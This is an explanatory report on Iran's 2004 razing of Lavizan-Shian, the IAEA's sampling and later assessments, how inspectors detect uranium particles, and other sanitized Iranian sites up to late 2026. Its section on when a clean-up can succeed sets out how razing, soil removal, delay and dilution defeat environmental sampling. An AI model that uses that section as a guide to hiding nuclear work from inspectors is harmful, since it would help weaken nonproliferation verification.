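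If the city was about to build the expressway there, that would explain the scraped ground, because road builders normally strip the topsoil. However, the IAEA's 2004 reports describe Iran's account without mentioning a road. Later satellite images could test the claim. Arms Control Wonk pointed readers to images of the site taken between 2000 and 2010, and joked about how hard it had become to build an innocent soccer pitch in Tehran. That suggests at least part of the land became a sports ground, although a road could have crossed another part.

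Even a real road project would not explain why Iran moved the rubble elsewhere and would not let the IAEA sample it. A government with an innocent reason for demolishing the buildings would have lost little by showing inspectors the debris, unless it had non-nuclear military secrets to protect. Iran did cite security when it withheld the equipment list.

### The visit and the negative samples

Inspectors were already in Iran on a wider mission when the IAEA asked for access to Lavizan-Shian. They visited the site on 28 June 2004. That day Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, told Reuters that they had taken environmental samples and would look at related equipment elsewhere in the country the next day. The inspectors collected both soil and vegetation, so Albright and colleagues were mistaken when they wrote in 2025 that the clean-up had been so thorough that no sampling was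 possible.

Before the IAEA published the results, a diplomat in Vienna said the samples had "come back negative so far", according to Gulf News' *No sign of nuke work at suspect Iran site*. The IAEA confirmed this in November 2004 and warned that the razing would have made detection very difficult.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how razing a site can make a negative uranium test less informative. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a site handled uranium, and assumes that a site which never handled any always tests negative. If an intact building that had handled uranium would test negative 10 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers the inspector's estimate to about 9 per cent. If razing and soil removal raise that rate to 90 per cent, the same result lowers the estimate only to about 47 per cent.

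The IAEA treated a different site similarly. In October 2003, its inspectors visited three locations at Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran that press and other public reports had linked to uranium enrichment. They could see the work there, and their samples were also negative. By November 2004, the IAEA had reported that it had found no nuclear-related activities at Kolahdouz, but it was still assessing information about Lavizan-Shian and waiting for more.

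The samples were better evidence against a large plant than against a small laboratory, because years of work with large amounts of uranium might well have left traces in deeper soil or on nearby vegetation. The activity the IAEA later alleged at Lavizan-Shian was small, involving a single metal disc. Most of the dust from such work would have settled indoors, on benches, floors and ducts that Iran had taken away. Uranium particles can survive some clean-ups, but inspectors have to be able to reach them.

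The negative result also weakened the IAEA's legal position. Its authority concerns nuclear material, and it noted in November 2004 that it had limited power to investigate possible weapons work without some link to such material. The agency had found no such link at Lavizan-Shian. Iran also restricted inspectors' use of their own cameras and the transfer of photographs to Vienna, which made later analysis harder.

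### Equipment, purchase records and enriched particles

Besides the whole-body counter and trailer from Lavizan-Shian, inspectors sampled a second counter at Esfahan in June 2004. By November the IAEA found Iran's account of the counters plausible, but Iran had still not produced the trailer that had reportedly housed the second counter. The IAEA's report that month gave results only for the soil and vegetation samples.

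Purchase records helped the IAEA continue its investigation. In October 2004 Iran gave the agency some information about the centre's efforts to buy dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that could help to enrich or convert uranium. In January 2006 the IAEA presented Iran with a list of high-vacuum equipment that the centre had bought, and asked to see it and take samples. The equipment was at a technical university, which had not been razed. Inspectors wiped surfaces there and found a small number of particles of natural and highly enriched uranium.

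The centre's former head had also been a professor at the university. He said he had used the centre's resources to buy vacuum equipment for university research, and Iran added that attempts to buy electric drives, power supplies and lasers had failed. Iran also told the IAEA that nobody had acquired or used the vacuum equipment for nuclear work, and that it was investigating how the particles got there.

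The particles are evidence about the Lavizan-Shian site only if the equipment had been there. A senior UN official's account in the Mail & Guardian suggested that Iran had moved it to the university from a physics laboratory at Lavizan-Shian before the razing. Arms Control Wonk likewise wrote that the equipment had been stored at the site. But if the professor's account is right, the equipment may have gone straight to the university, in which case the particles would connect enriched uranium to the centre's purchases but not to its buildings.

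The source of the uranium was also uncertain. One diplomat told the Mail & Guardian that it wasn't clear whether the particles came from imported centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, or from something new. Arms Control Wonk reported that the particles were enriched to 36 and 54 per cent, and that Iran blamed contamination by the supplier, which press reports identified as Pakistan. Iran's explanation had some support. The IAEA had already found particles of 36 per cent enrichment at several places in Iran, mainly where there were imported centrifuge parts, and had concluded in 2004 that the sampling data tended, on balance, to support a foreign origin for much of this contamination. The vacuum equipment could have picked up particles from the same parts. If so, Iran need not have enriched any uranium at Lavizan-Shian. But somebody would have used the equipment near centrifuge components,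 which would still be hard to reconcile with a purely academic purpose.

The IAEA raised the purchases again in January and February 2008, asking Iran whether they were connected to alleged studies on uranium conversion, explosives testing and a missile warhead. The centre's buildings had been gone for almost four years by then, but its suppliers, foreign governments and the university had all kept evidence that inspectors could use.

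### The archive and the uranium disc

The most detailed evidence surfaced in 2018, when Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, smuggled Iran's nuclear archive out of the country. The Truth International, a news outlet, reported that much of what the IAEA later found was based on Mossad's intelligence. Albright and colleagues say that the IAEA now has the entire archive. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), the IAEA describes its basis more broadly, saying it evaluated all the relevant information available to it. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much a particular finding depends on the archive.

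In 2019 the IAEA began asking Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at four locations, including Lavizan-Shian. Inspectors visited the other three in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each, although Iran had altered those sites too. The IAEA did not go back to Lavizan-Shian. It judged in 2021 that the levelling and sanitizing had left nothing for inspectors to verify there.

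The IAEA sent Iran its assessment of the site in January 2022 and informed its board in March. It assessed that somebody at Lavizan-Shian had drilled a disc of natural uranium metal to make flakes, and had then processed the flakes chemically, at least twice. Iran had declared neither the work nor the uranium. The assessment contradicted Iran's August 2004 statement that the site had held no declarable nuclear material.

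The IAEA also told Iran in January 2022 that it regarded the issue as "no longer outstanding at this stage". It expected little from further efforts because Iran was providing too little information, the site had been levelled, and many years had passed. The IAEA had not accepted an Iranian explanation. It repeated its assessment of the site in later reports, including one in February 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024), and another in February 2025. Iran's clean-up therefore helped end active questioning about the site but did not change the IAEA's view of what happened there.

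Uranium accounts from another laboratory in Tehran, Jabr Ibn Hayan, provide a partial check on the archive. In March 2022 inspectors verified uranium waste and metal from the laboratory as Iran dissolved it, and the amount did not match the 302.7 kilograms Iran had declared. Iran's correction to its accounts in February 2024 showed that the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA then reviewed the laboratory's experiments from 1995 to 2000, in which Iran had made uranium metal. In May 2024 it told Iran that some of the uranium was missing and that measurement errors could not explain the gap.

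In 2025 the IAEA connected this gap to the disc. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency assessed that the metal used at Lavizan-Shian was part of about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal from the same laboratory. For comparison, Iran had told the IAEA in 2004 that its metal-making experiments from 1995 to early 2002 produced 126.4 kilograms. Iran rejects the IAEA's calculation and says the laboratory's material has been under IAEA seal since 2003, but that seal cannot account for metal that left the laboratory earlier. The gap in the laboratory's accounts does not show where the metal went, so the IAEA needed other information to place some of it at Lavizan-Shian.

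### The comprehensive report of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full assessment of past and present issues in Iran, and the IAEA issued the report on 31 May 2025. According to The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025), the IAEA wrote that Iran had used the disc at least twice in 2003 to make neutron sources, components that help start the chain reaction in a nuclear weapon. The IAEA described the tests as small-scale.

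Iran had said that the Physics Research Centre closed in 1998, so work at the site in 2003 would have taken place while the Biological Study Centre and the Applied Physics Institute were there. It would also have been less than fifteen months before the satellite photographed bare ground. If the IAEA is right, the soil samples taken in 2004 did not detect work done at most eighteen months earlier.

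The IAEA also concluded that Lavizan-Shian had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues identify this as the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons programme of that period, and say that the Physics Research Centre supplied it with people, equipment and material. The IAEA found indications that Iran had developed neutron detector housings at Lavizan-Shian and had used an identical housing in a 2003 explosive test at Marivan, another of the four locations.

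The IAEA's written report listed three locations where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities: Lavizan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. In *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, in June 2025, Grossi replaced Lavizan-Shian with Marivan because he was listing the places where inspectors had found uranium particles. The report listed places where the IAEA judged that Iran had used or stored undeclared material, and at Marivan it had found only a plan to use some. Lavizan-Shian is therefore the only location on the report's list where the IAEA reached its conclusion without finding uranium at the site.

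### Iran's objections and the board's response

Iran answered on 3 June 2025, in the note that also described the expressway. It argued that the IAEA had closed the Lavizan-Shian issue in 2004 and cited the agency's report of November that year, but in that report the IAEA said it was still assessing the site. Iran also pointed out that the board had closed its consideration of past issues in December 2015. This objection is stronger, because a state needs to know when an investigation is over. But the board could not have taken account of the archive, which Israel took more than two years later.

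Iran also complained that the claims about a metal disc and neutron sources were new and that the IAEA had provided no supporting documents. The IAEA had sent Iran its assessment in 2022, so the claim about the disc was not new. The claim about neutron sources may have been, since the IAEA did not say the disc was for that purpose when it summarised the 2022 assessment in February 2025.

Iran objected mainly to the source of the evidence. It said the assessments of the four locations came entirely from Israel, which it accused of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists. It called documents about some of the other locations forged, and said the accusations about Lavizan-Shian were based on invalid sources. Israel has an obvious interest in the outcome, and the IAEA has not published the documents for others to examine.

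The best evidence for the archive's reliability comes from the other three locations, where inspectors found processed uranium. Iran attributes the particles at two of them to sabotage. Unless that is true, the information that led the IAEA to these places was broadly right about where Iran had handled nuclear material. This makes the same information more credible on Lavizan-Shian, but it does not prove that any particular document about the disc is authentic. The razing removed physical traces that might have confirmed or contradicted those documents, so Iran also lost a possible way to clear itself.

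On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution passed with 19 votes out of 35 and was the first such finding in twenty years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. In the published resolution, the board noted the conclusion about Lavizan-Shian and criticised Iran for "extensive sanitization". But the formal finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019, not the razing itself. The board demanded an explanation for the uranium particles at two other locations, but not for Lavizan-Shian, where there were no particles to explain.

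### The file in late 2026

The dispute over Lavizan-Shian has not progressed since. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law enacted in July, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Attackers hit nuclear facilities again in another war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The IAEA now reports on Iran to the UN Security Council as well as to its own board, as in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

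The IAEA's most urgent questions are about newer material. In its report of 13 November 2026, it expressed concern about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which it has been unable to verify since the bombing, and about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors have never seen. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the inspectors have visited only one facility since June 2025, the Bushehr power station. Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling at the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November.

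The uranium from Lavizan-Shian is still unaccounted for. In 2025 the IAEA could not determine whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. Another visit to the site would not answer that question. The IAEA would need Iranian records, access to the people who did the work, or the material itself, and it can get none of these while Iran refuses to discuss inspections.

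## Why uranium particles can survive a clean-up

Inspectors found processed uranium at al-Kibar in 2008, eight months after Syria levelled the ground, but found none at Lavizan-Shian in 2004. Uranium dust is hard to remove completely because the particles are tiny, numerous and slow to dissolve. It is also easy to miss because inspectors can take only small samples from a large site.

### How handling uranium makes dust

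Most work with uranium releases particles, many only a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Drilling or grinding the metal breaks off fragments, and pouring oxide powder raises dust. If uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment plants, leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid particles. Fine pieces of uranium metal can also catch fire by themselves and burn to oxide. Environmental sampling depends on the principle that every process, "no matter how leak tight", emits a little material, according to *Environmental sample analysis*, a page by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

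In still air, a one-micrometre sphere of uranium dioxide falls a little over a metre an hour, so draughts can carry it into ducts, ceiling spaces and cracks before it settles. A ten-micrometre sphere falls nearly a hundred times faster and usually lands close to where it formed.

### What a New York factory left behind

Some of the best evidence on how long the particles last comes from Colonie, New York. A National Lead plant there worked with uranium from 1958 to 1984, mostly depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment and contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The fine metal scrap could ignite, so the company burned it to oxide in a furnace. In 1979 the state investigated claims that the exhaust had bypassed the filters on the furnace stack, and it temporarily closed the plant for excessive emissions, according to *Colonie FUSRAP Site* (Watters and Moore, 2016).

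*The distribution of depleted uranium contamination in Colonie, NY, USA* (Lloyd, Chenery and Parrish, 2009) estimates that about 4.8 tonnes of uranium escaped from the factory. At a site 5.1 kilometres away, at least a third of the uranium in the top five centimetres of soil was depleted uranium. The contamination decreased exponentially with depth, and earthworms could have carried down the particles found below the surface.

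*The morphologies and compositions of depleted uranium particles from an environmental case-study* reports that the particles survived more than 25 years in soil and dust. Most still had the shape in which they left the furnace, though some had corrosion pits. The spherical ones were mainly two oxides that are among the least soluble forms of uranium, so rain and groundwater dissolve them slowly.

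The US government then carried out a much larger clean-up than Syria or Iran is known to have attempted. It removed the factory buildings, and by 2007 army engineers had dug out 135,000 cubic yards of contaminated soil, according to the US Department of Energy. That is enough to cover the whole factory site more than two metres deep.

Depleted uranium nevertheless remained in nearby homes and businesses. Army engineers studied dust from these buildings between 2011 and 2014, at least 27 years after the plant had closed. Watters and Moore report that over 95 per cent of the samples contained more uranium than the average at a comparison property eight kilometres away. Dust from one garage attic contained almost 900 times that average. In six homes, the engineers sampled both living areas and little-used spaces such as attics. The little-used spaces had higher levels in four of the six, but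 even after decades of ordinary housework, the average in the living areas of every home was still above the comparison level.

The engineers concluded in a preliminary assessment that this uranium posed no unacceptable health risk. A building can therefore be safe to live in and still contain enough uranium for a laboratory to identify. A state that wants to hide past work has to clean far more thoroughly than one that only wants to protect health. But Colonie is an extreme case. Its factory released tonnes of uranium over many years, whereas the IAEA's allegation about Lavizan-Shian concerns a single metal disc.

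How long particles last depends on their surroundings. For *Characterization of Uranium Oxide Microparticles for Quality Control in Nuclear Safeguards Applications*, Hammerich (2024) stored manufactured particles in four atmospheres for more than a year. Those in water-saturated air changed chemically and lost some of their uranium, while the rest stayed stable. Wet ground might therefore destroy some kinds of particle faster than the Colonie results suggest.

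### From the cotton cloth to the mass spectrometer

Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check* (2017), technicians seal each kit of six to ten cloths and two pairs of gloves in a clean room, and inspectors open it only where they take the sample. The IAEA removes the country and place from the labels before sending the samples to outside laboratories. It also sends blind control samples to check the laboratories' work.

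Each cloth is first screened. The IAEA's manual of safeguards techniques (2011) describes an hour of gamma-ray counting, which can reveal radioactive products from a reactor, and four to five hours under X-rays, which show where uranium lies on the cloth. The X-ray method can detect uranium down to about 35 billionths of a gram per square centimetre, or roughly 7,000 one-micrometre particles, so a cloth may still carry many particles even if screening finds nothing.

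Laboratories then usually carry out two kinds of analysis. In bulk analysis, chemists burn the cloth, dissolve the ash in acid, separate out the uranium and measure it with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight. The spectrometer can detect around a thousandth of a trillionth of a gram, about 5,000 times less than the uranium in a single one-micrometre particle. But bulk analysis gives only an average for the cloth, so ordinary dust containing natural uranium can mask a few enriched particles.

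For particle analysis, technicians look for individual uranium grains. In one method, they lay the dust on a plastic film and irradiate it in a reactor, where uranium-235 atoms split and leave tracks that mark the particle's position. In another, they fire a beam of ions at the dust and sort the atoms it knocks loose. The Joint Research Centre says its ion-beam instrument can locate the uranium among millions of dust particles and measure the isotopes of single particles within 24 hours. These two were still the standard methods in February 2026, and both were expensive and slow, according to *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026).

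| Analysis | What it can reveal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Reactor products, larger amounts of uranium | About 35 billionths of a gram of uranium per square centimetre (X-rays) |
| Bulk analysis | Total uranium and its average isotopes | About 10⁻¹⁵ gram |
| Isotopes of single particles | Enrichment, past use in a reactor | Down to about 0.1 micrometres, with less precision |
| Electron microscopy | Shape, chemical composition, likely process | Analysts must first find the particle |
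| Thorium dating | Time since purification | Small, young or unenriched particles contain too little thorium |

A one-micrometre particle of natural uranium oxide contains about ten billion uranium atoms, of which 72 million are uranium-235. If the uranium is enriched to 93 per cent, about 9.3 billion of the atoms are uranium-235. Ion-beam instruments can measure the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in a pure particle of this size to within 1 to 5 per cent, which is easily precise enough to distinguish natural uranium from depleted or enriched uranium. A particle of natural uranium that has been in a reactor can also contain millions of plutonium atoms.

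When particles lie close together, the ion-beam instrument may blend them and give an enrichment that no particle in the sample has. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) describes a new method that combines the instrument with handling of single particles under an electron microscope, so that the particles can be measured automatically overnight.

If someone has processed uranium but not enriched it, isotopes cannot reveal the processing, so at sites such as al-Kibar the evidence has to come from shape and chemistry. At Colonie, for example, analysts found tiny, often hollow spheres that formed when droplets of molten uranium burned. Uranium does not occur in this form in ordinary soil.

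### Dating a particle

Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 at a known rate. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how long ago the purification took place:

age in years ≈ (thorium-230 atoms ÷ uranium-234 atoms) ÷ 0.00000282

A one-micrometre particle of uranium enriched to 93 per cent contains about 100 million uranium-234 atoms, and about 2,800 of them decay to thorium in ten years. A particle of natural uranium of the same size starts with only 550,000, of which about 16 decay in that time. Instruments count only a small fraction of the atoms in a particle, so analysts may detect none of the thorium atoms. Larger particles are easier to date. Suzuki, of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, describes work on single particles eight to nine micrometres across that had been purified 61 years earlier, which dated the purification to within about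 six years.

Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators*, tested the method on 91 highly enriched particles over about three and a half years. The measured ages increased in step with the true ones but were about 0.2 years too high, because the purification had left 0.7 per cent of the old thorium behind. A cruder purification would cause a larger error in the same direction.

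Analysts reportedly dated two uranium particles from Turquzabad in Iran to 2004 or earlier, according to *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019). If some thorium remained in the uranium after processing, it could have been processed later than the date suggests.

### Uranium from somewhere else

A genuine uranium particle may still have come from outside the site. Mines, fuel plants, reactors and munitions all release such particles, as *Toxicity, Cellular Uptake, and Intracellular Fate of Particulate and Dissolved Uranium* notes. After the discovery at Turquzabad, an Iranian official said, "Particles can fly anywhere." Uranium from the factory at Colonie did travel more than five kilometres, but investigators could map the contamination, which was heaviest near the plant and in the direction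 of the prevailing winds. Inspectors can check for a similar pattern by sampling around a suspect site as well as on it. If the particles are concentrated on the site, wind is unlikely to have carried them there.

Isotopes can also help rule a source in or out. In natural uranium, uranium-238 and uranium-234 emit about equal amounts of radioactivity. In the Colonie factory's uranium, the ratio of uranium-238 activity to uranium-234 activity was about 5.3. After subtracting the natural background, Watters and Moore found an average ratio of 5.2 in the more contaminated dust samples, which ties nearly all of the extra uranium to the factory. The IAEA made a similar comparison when Syria blamed Israeli missiles for the particles at al-Kibar.

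A particle's shape is weaker evidence of its origin when two possible sources involve similar heat. The hollow spheres at Colonie resemble particles that form when depleted-uranium shells hit armour, so an analyst with only a microscope could wrongly attribute particles from a scrap furnace to a battlefield.

The dispute over Iran's vacuum equipment showed that contamination on imported equipment is harder to rule out, because a supplier may have handled the same type of uranium that inspectors suspect the state of using. Analysts then need samples or records from the supplier. Inspectors and laboratories could also contaminate a sample. Sealed kits and clean rooms reduce that risk, and control samples help reveal mistakes.

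### One gram of uranium dioxide

Stephan Vogt, who headed the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen where, however well you clean, "a speck of material dust always remains". A sphere of uranium dioxide one micrometre across weighs about 5.7 trillionths of a gram, so one gram is enough for about 170 billion of them. A clean-up that removed 99.9999 per cent of these particles would leave about 170,000.

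Suppose these particles are spread evenly over 1,000 square metres of floors and walls in a building that is still standing, at about 170 per square metre. If an inspector wipes a tenth of a square metre with each of six cloths, and each cloth picks up only a tenth of the particles it passes over, the cloths would collect about ten particles in total. The inspector would almost certainly have at least one to send to the laboratory.

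Suppose instead that the same 170,000 particles are mixed into the top five centimetres of soil across one hectare. That layer weighs around 750 tonnes, so there would be one particle in roughly every four kilograms. An inspector who took ten 100-gram samples would have about a one in five chance of collecting a particle, and the laboratory would still have to find it.

Bulk analysis of the soil would not detect the leftover uranium. The particles weigh a millionth of a gram in total, while the same layer of soil would contain nearly 800 grams of natural uranium if it resembled the soil at Colonie. The method that Lloyd and colleagues used there could detect depleted uranium at 50 billionths of a gram per gram of soil. The leftover uranium would be about forty million times too dilute for that method, even if it were depleted and so had a different mix of isotopes from the soil's own uranium.

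The example may also overstate the amount of dust. Most of the uranium in a workshop stays in the workpiece, containers or collected scrap, so a team might handle a kilogram and release much less than a gram. A gram also makes fewer particles if they are larger. A sphere ten micrometres across weighs a thousand times as much as a one-micrometre sphere, so the same gram would make only 170 million of them, and the same clean-up would leave about 170.

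Taking many more samples would improve the odds of finding a particle, but laboratory time is limited. The IAEA says that over 400 environmental samples are analysed each year on average, across all countries. Several hundred samples from one cleared field would be about a year's normal work.

### When a clean-up can succeed

A clean-up is most likely to succeed where there was little loose uranium. Work in sealed equipment releases far less than open drilling or burning, and most of what escapes may stay inside the enclosure and its filters. If the state then removes the equipment, the room may contain very few particles. Even if every process emits something, as the Joint Research Centre's principle holds, the amount could be too small to show up in a handful of samples.

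Removing the building and the soil under it works better than scrubbing, because it takes away the places where particles collect. The army engineers at Colonie expected to find the most uranium in undisturbed parts of buildings, which a razed site no longer has. New soil or rubble brought in from elsewhere would dilute whatever remains. However, removing a site's soil does not clean the neighbours' roofs and attics. If a plant released a lot of dust, inspectors might still find some there, provided the state lets them look.

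Delay also helps the state, because rain and digging spread the particles through the soil, cleaning and renovation remove dust from buildings, and fresh dust dilutes what is left. The uranium itself barely decays, since uranium-238 has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years. The Colonie particles show that even decades may not be enough after a large release, but a small one could become undetectable much sooner.

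Inspectors may also sample the wrong place. Dust from a small experiment may have stayed in one room or one ventilation duct, and once the building is gone, as at Lavizan-Shian, inspectors may not know where that spot was.

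## How delay before access affected other cleaned sites

Lavizan-Shian is the only cleaned site in Iran where sampling found no uranium. Iran also altered part of the Parchin military complex, a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, and three undeclared locations called Turquzabad, Marivan and Varamin. Samples from all five contained uranium, in one case sixteen years after the buildings were demolished. Establishing what the uranium had been for and where the rest of it went was much harder.

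### Kalaye Electric and Parchin

In February 2003 the IAEA asked Iran about public reports that it might have enriched uranium at the Kalaye workshop. Iran answered that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but that all testing had been by simulation, without nuclear material, according to the IAEA (2003). Inspectors first visited in March. Iran was still refusing to let them take samples in mid-July, but agreed in August.

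By then, the workshop's walls had gone and much of the complex had new paint, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The newspaper also says that Iran refused the inspectors access in March, but they must have seen part of the premises, because the IAEA noted "considerable modification" since that visit. The IAEA warned that the changes might make its samples less accurate.

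The August samples nevertheless contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. The IAEA discussed the results with Iran on 16 September. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride gas. The tests had used 1.9 kilograms of imported gas that Iran had earlier said was lost through leaking valves.

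Iran faced other pressure besides the particles. Inspectors had noticed in March that the gas was missing from its cylinders. IAEA experts had also judged that Iran could not have developed its centrifuges so far without testing them with gas, and the board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully.

Iran's admission did not explain the particles, because Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2 per cent. It attributed them to contamination from imported parts. The IAEA could investigate this claim only because Iran listed the parts, let inspectors sample them, and arranged a meeting with the former head of its centrifuge research. By late 2004 the results tended to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination. The IAEA came closer to a full explanation at Kalaye than at any other cleaned site in Iran.

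At Parchin, the IAEA was interested in a building that reportedly held a large chamber for explosive tests. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018) report in *New Information about the Parchin Site* that Iran had stopped the work there by early 2004 and began altering the site in 2012, once it realised the IAEA wanted access. Over several years, crews emptied and modified buildings, laid asphalt around them and washed down surfaces.

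In 2015 Iran gave the IAEA access to one building. Iranian technicians took the samples, which was not the IAEA's normal procedure, and the samples still contained some uranium particles. A negative result would have been hard to trust under this arrangement, but the positive result is less open to doubt because Iran had no obvious reason to add uranium to its own samples.

The IAEA found that Iran's account of the building did not match what the agency saw there, but it issued its final assessment in December 2015 without all the answers it had asked for. As of October 2018, the agency's later reports had not mentioned a return visit or any attempt to explain the particles. Photographs from the archive Israel seized in 2018 showed a chamber inside the building, though Iran had said there was none. Albright and colleagues matched nine features in the photographs to satellite images of the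 site.

The archive also describes tests at Parchin of neutron sources containing natural uranium, and these tests may have produced the particles. The IAEA had not visited a second building, Taleghan 2, which held a smaller chamber and an X-ray system for observing explosions. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2* argues that it is "long past time" for the IAEA to raise this building with Iran again.

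### Turquzabad

Turquzabad was a yard in Tehran with a warehouse and shipping containers. The IAEA assessed that Iran kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment there from 2009 to 2018. Israel announced on 30 April 2018 that it had the archive, and Iran emptied the yard over the summer. By 20 September almost all the containers had gone. A week later Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, named the site at the United Nations.

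The clean-up continued after the speech. Albright and colleagues used satellite images to follow what they consider a second round of sanitizing. In December crews spread earth or crushed rock where some of the containers had stood, then covered nearly all of it with rubble. The rubble piles were largest on 19 February 2019, three days before the inspectors came.

The inspectors still found processed natural uranium, and further analysis found particles of low-enriched uranium, some with up to 18 per cent uranium-235. Iran suggested that the yard had handled scrap from a declared uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The IAEA checked this and found that the particles lacked impurities common at that plant.

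Iran also blamed sabotage. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at a warehouse in the area and asked whether the cameras had recorded any saboteurs. Iran said it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech, but photographs, including some in Iranian media, showed them there earlier. In May 2025 Iran gave the IAEA documents and two printed emails about a network that it said might have planted uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. The IAEA replied that this was unsubstantiated and did not change its assessment.

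Years later, uranium at a different site partly explained the particles. Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory had made most of its uranium metal from a single foreign supplier's material, which contained a characteristic trace of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. In 2022 the IAEA took samples while Iran was dissolving the laboratory's metal and waste at Esfahan. Some of the natural uranium particles from Turquzabad had the same isotopic signature. The IAEA also assessed that material or equipment from Varamin had been in the yard. It has no assessment of where the low-enriched particles came from.

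The contents of the containers are still missing. According to the IAEA, Iran dismantled some containers in the yard and may have moved others away intact. Iran said it had cut them all up for scrap and sent them to a smelter, and it showed inspectors a video of how quickly this could be done. Satellite images do not fully support its account. The IAEA was willing to visit the smelter, but said a visit would not reveal where the contents had gone.

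### Marivan and Varamin

Soon after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad, Iran began demolishing buildings at Marivan, a remote site near the town of Abadeh. The IAEA assessed that Iran had tested explosives there in 2003, including four tests with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, which compress the core of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA saw the demolition on satellite images and asked Iran on 17 July 2019 to stop. Work in the site's support area continued until December.

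Iran refused access in January 2020, and inspectors did not reach the site until 27 August. They found particles of depleted uranium in the support area but could not enter a control bunker at the explosives range. Iran demolished the bunker the following winter, so even after the visit, the remaining evidence was not protected.

Iran said the bunker had sheltered crews disposing of old munitions. The IAEA considered this technically implausible, because the crews could have stood further away at a large outdoor range. Iran suggested that the uranium had come from another country's mining work in the 1960s and 1970s.

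In May 2023 the IAEA told its board that the Marivan matter was "no longer outstanding at this stage", as it had said earlier about Lavizan-Shian. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA later made clear that this did not mean "resolved". The IAEA still does not know whether Iran carried out the further tests it had planned at Marivan, which might have used nuclear material.

Varamin had been empty for far longer. The IAEA assessed that it was a pilot plant where Iran processed uranium ore and converted it to oxide between 1999 and 2003. Around 2003, workers sorted the equipment by how contaminated it was and whether it was essential, and packed it into 13 containers. Between January and May 2004 Iran demolished most of the buildings and scraped the ground.

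The IAEA raised the site with Iran in August 2019. Iran refused access, as at Marivan, and inspectors did not arrive until 28 September 2020. They found processed natural uranium. Iran blamed sabotage and then said the site had produced sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt. The IAEA rejected that account because the samples, satellite images and other information did not support it. It concluded that the containers had gone to Turquzabad and stayed there until 2018, so Iran had moved some of the evidence to a place where inspectors later found traces of it.

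### Mojdeh and access since the bombing

In June 2025, Israel bombed the Mojdeh site, also known as Lavisan 2, in northern Tehran. Iran International's *Iran clean-up at nuclear site may remove key evidence, research group says* (2025) reports that Iran cleared the damaged buildings between early July and mid-August. The buildings were associated with the Institute for Applied Physics and the Shahid Karimi Group, which the United States has sanctioned for work on explosives and missiles. The IAEA had linked Mojdeh to Iran's nuclear weapons programme of the early 2000s but had never received permission to inspect it.

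The Institute for Science and International Security, which analysed the satellite images, said the speed of the work made it look like sanitizing. But a city also has ordinary reasons to clear bombed buildings quickly, and Iran had not commented on the images when the analysis appeared. As at al-Kibar, the bombing gave the government a reason to clear the site and made the buildings easier to remove.

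Nobody outside Iran has publicly established whether it cleared other sites the same way after the 2026 strikes, and inspectors have had little chance to find out. In February 2026 the IAEA called inspections "indispensable and urgent", according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. By then, Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed enrichment sites since June 2025.

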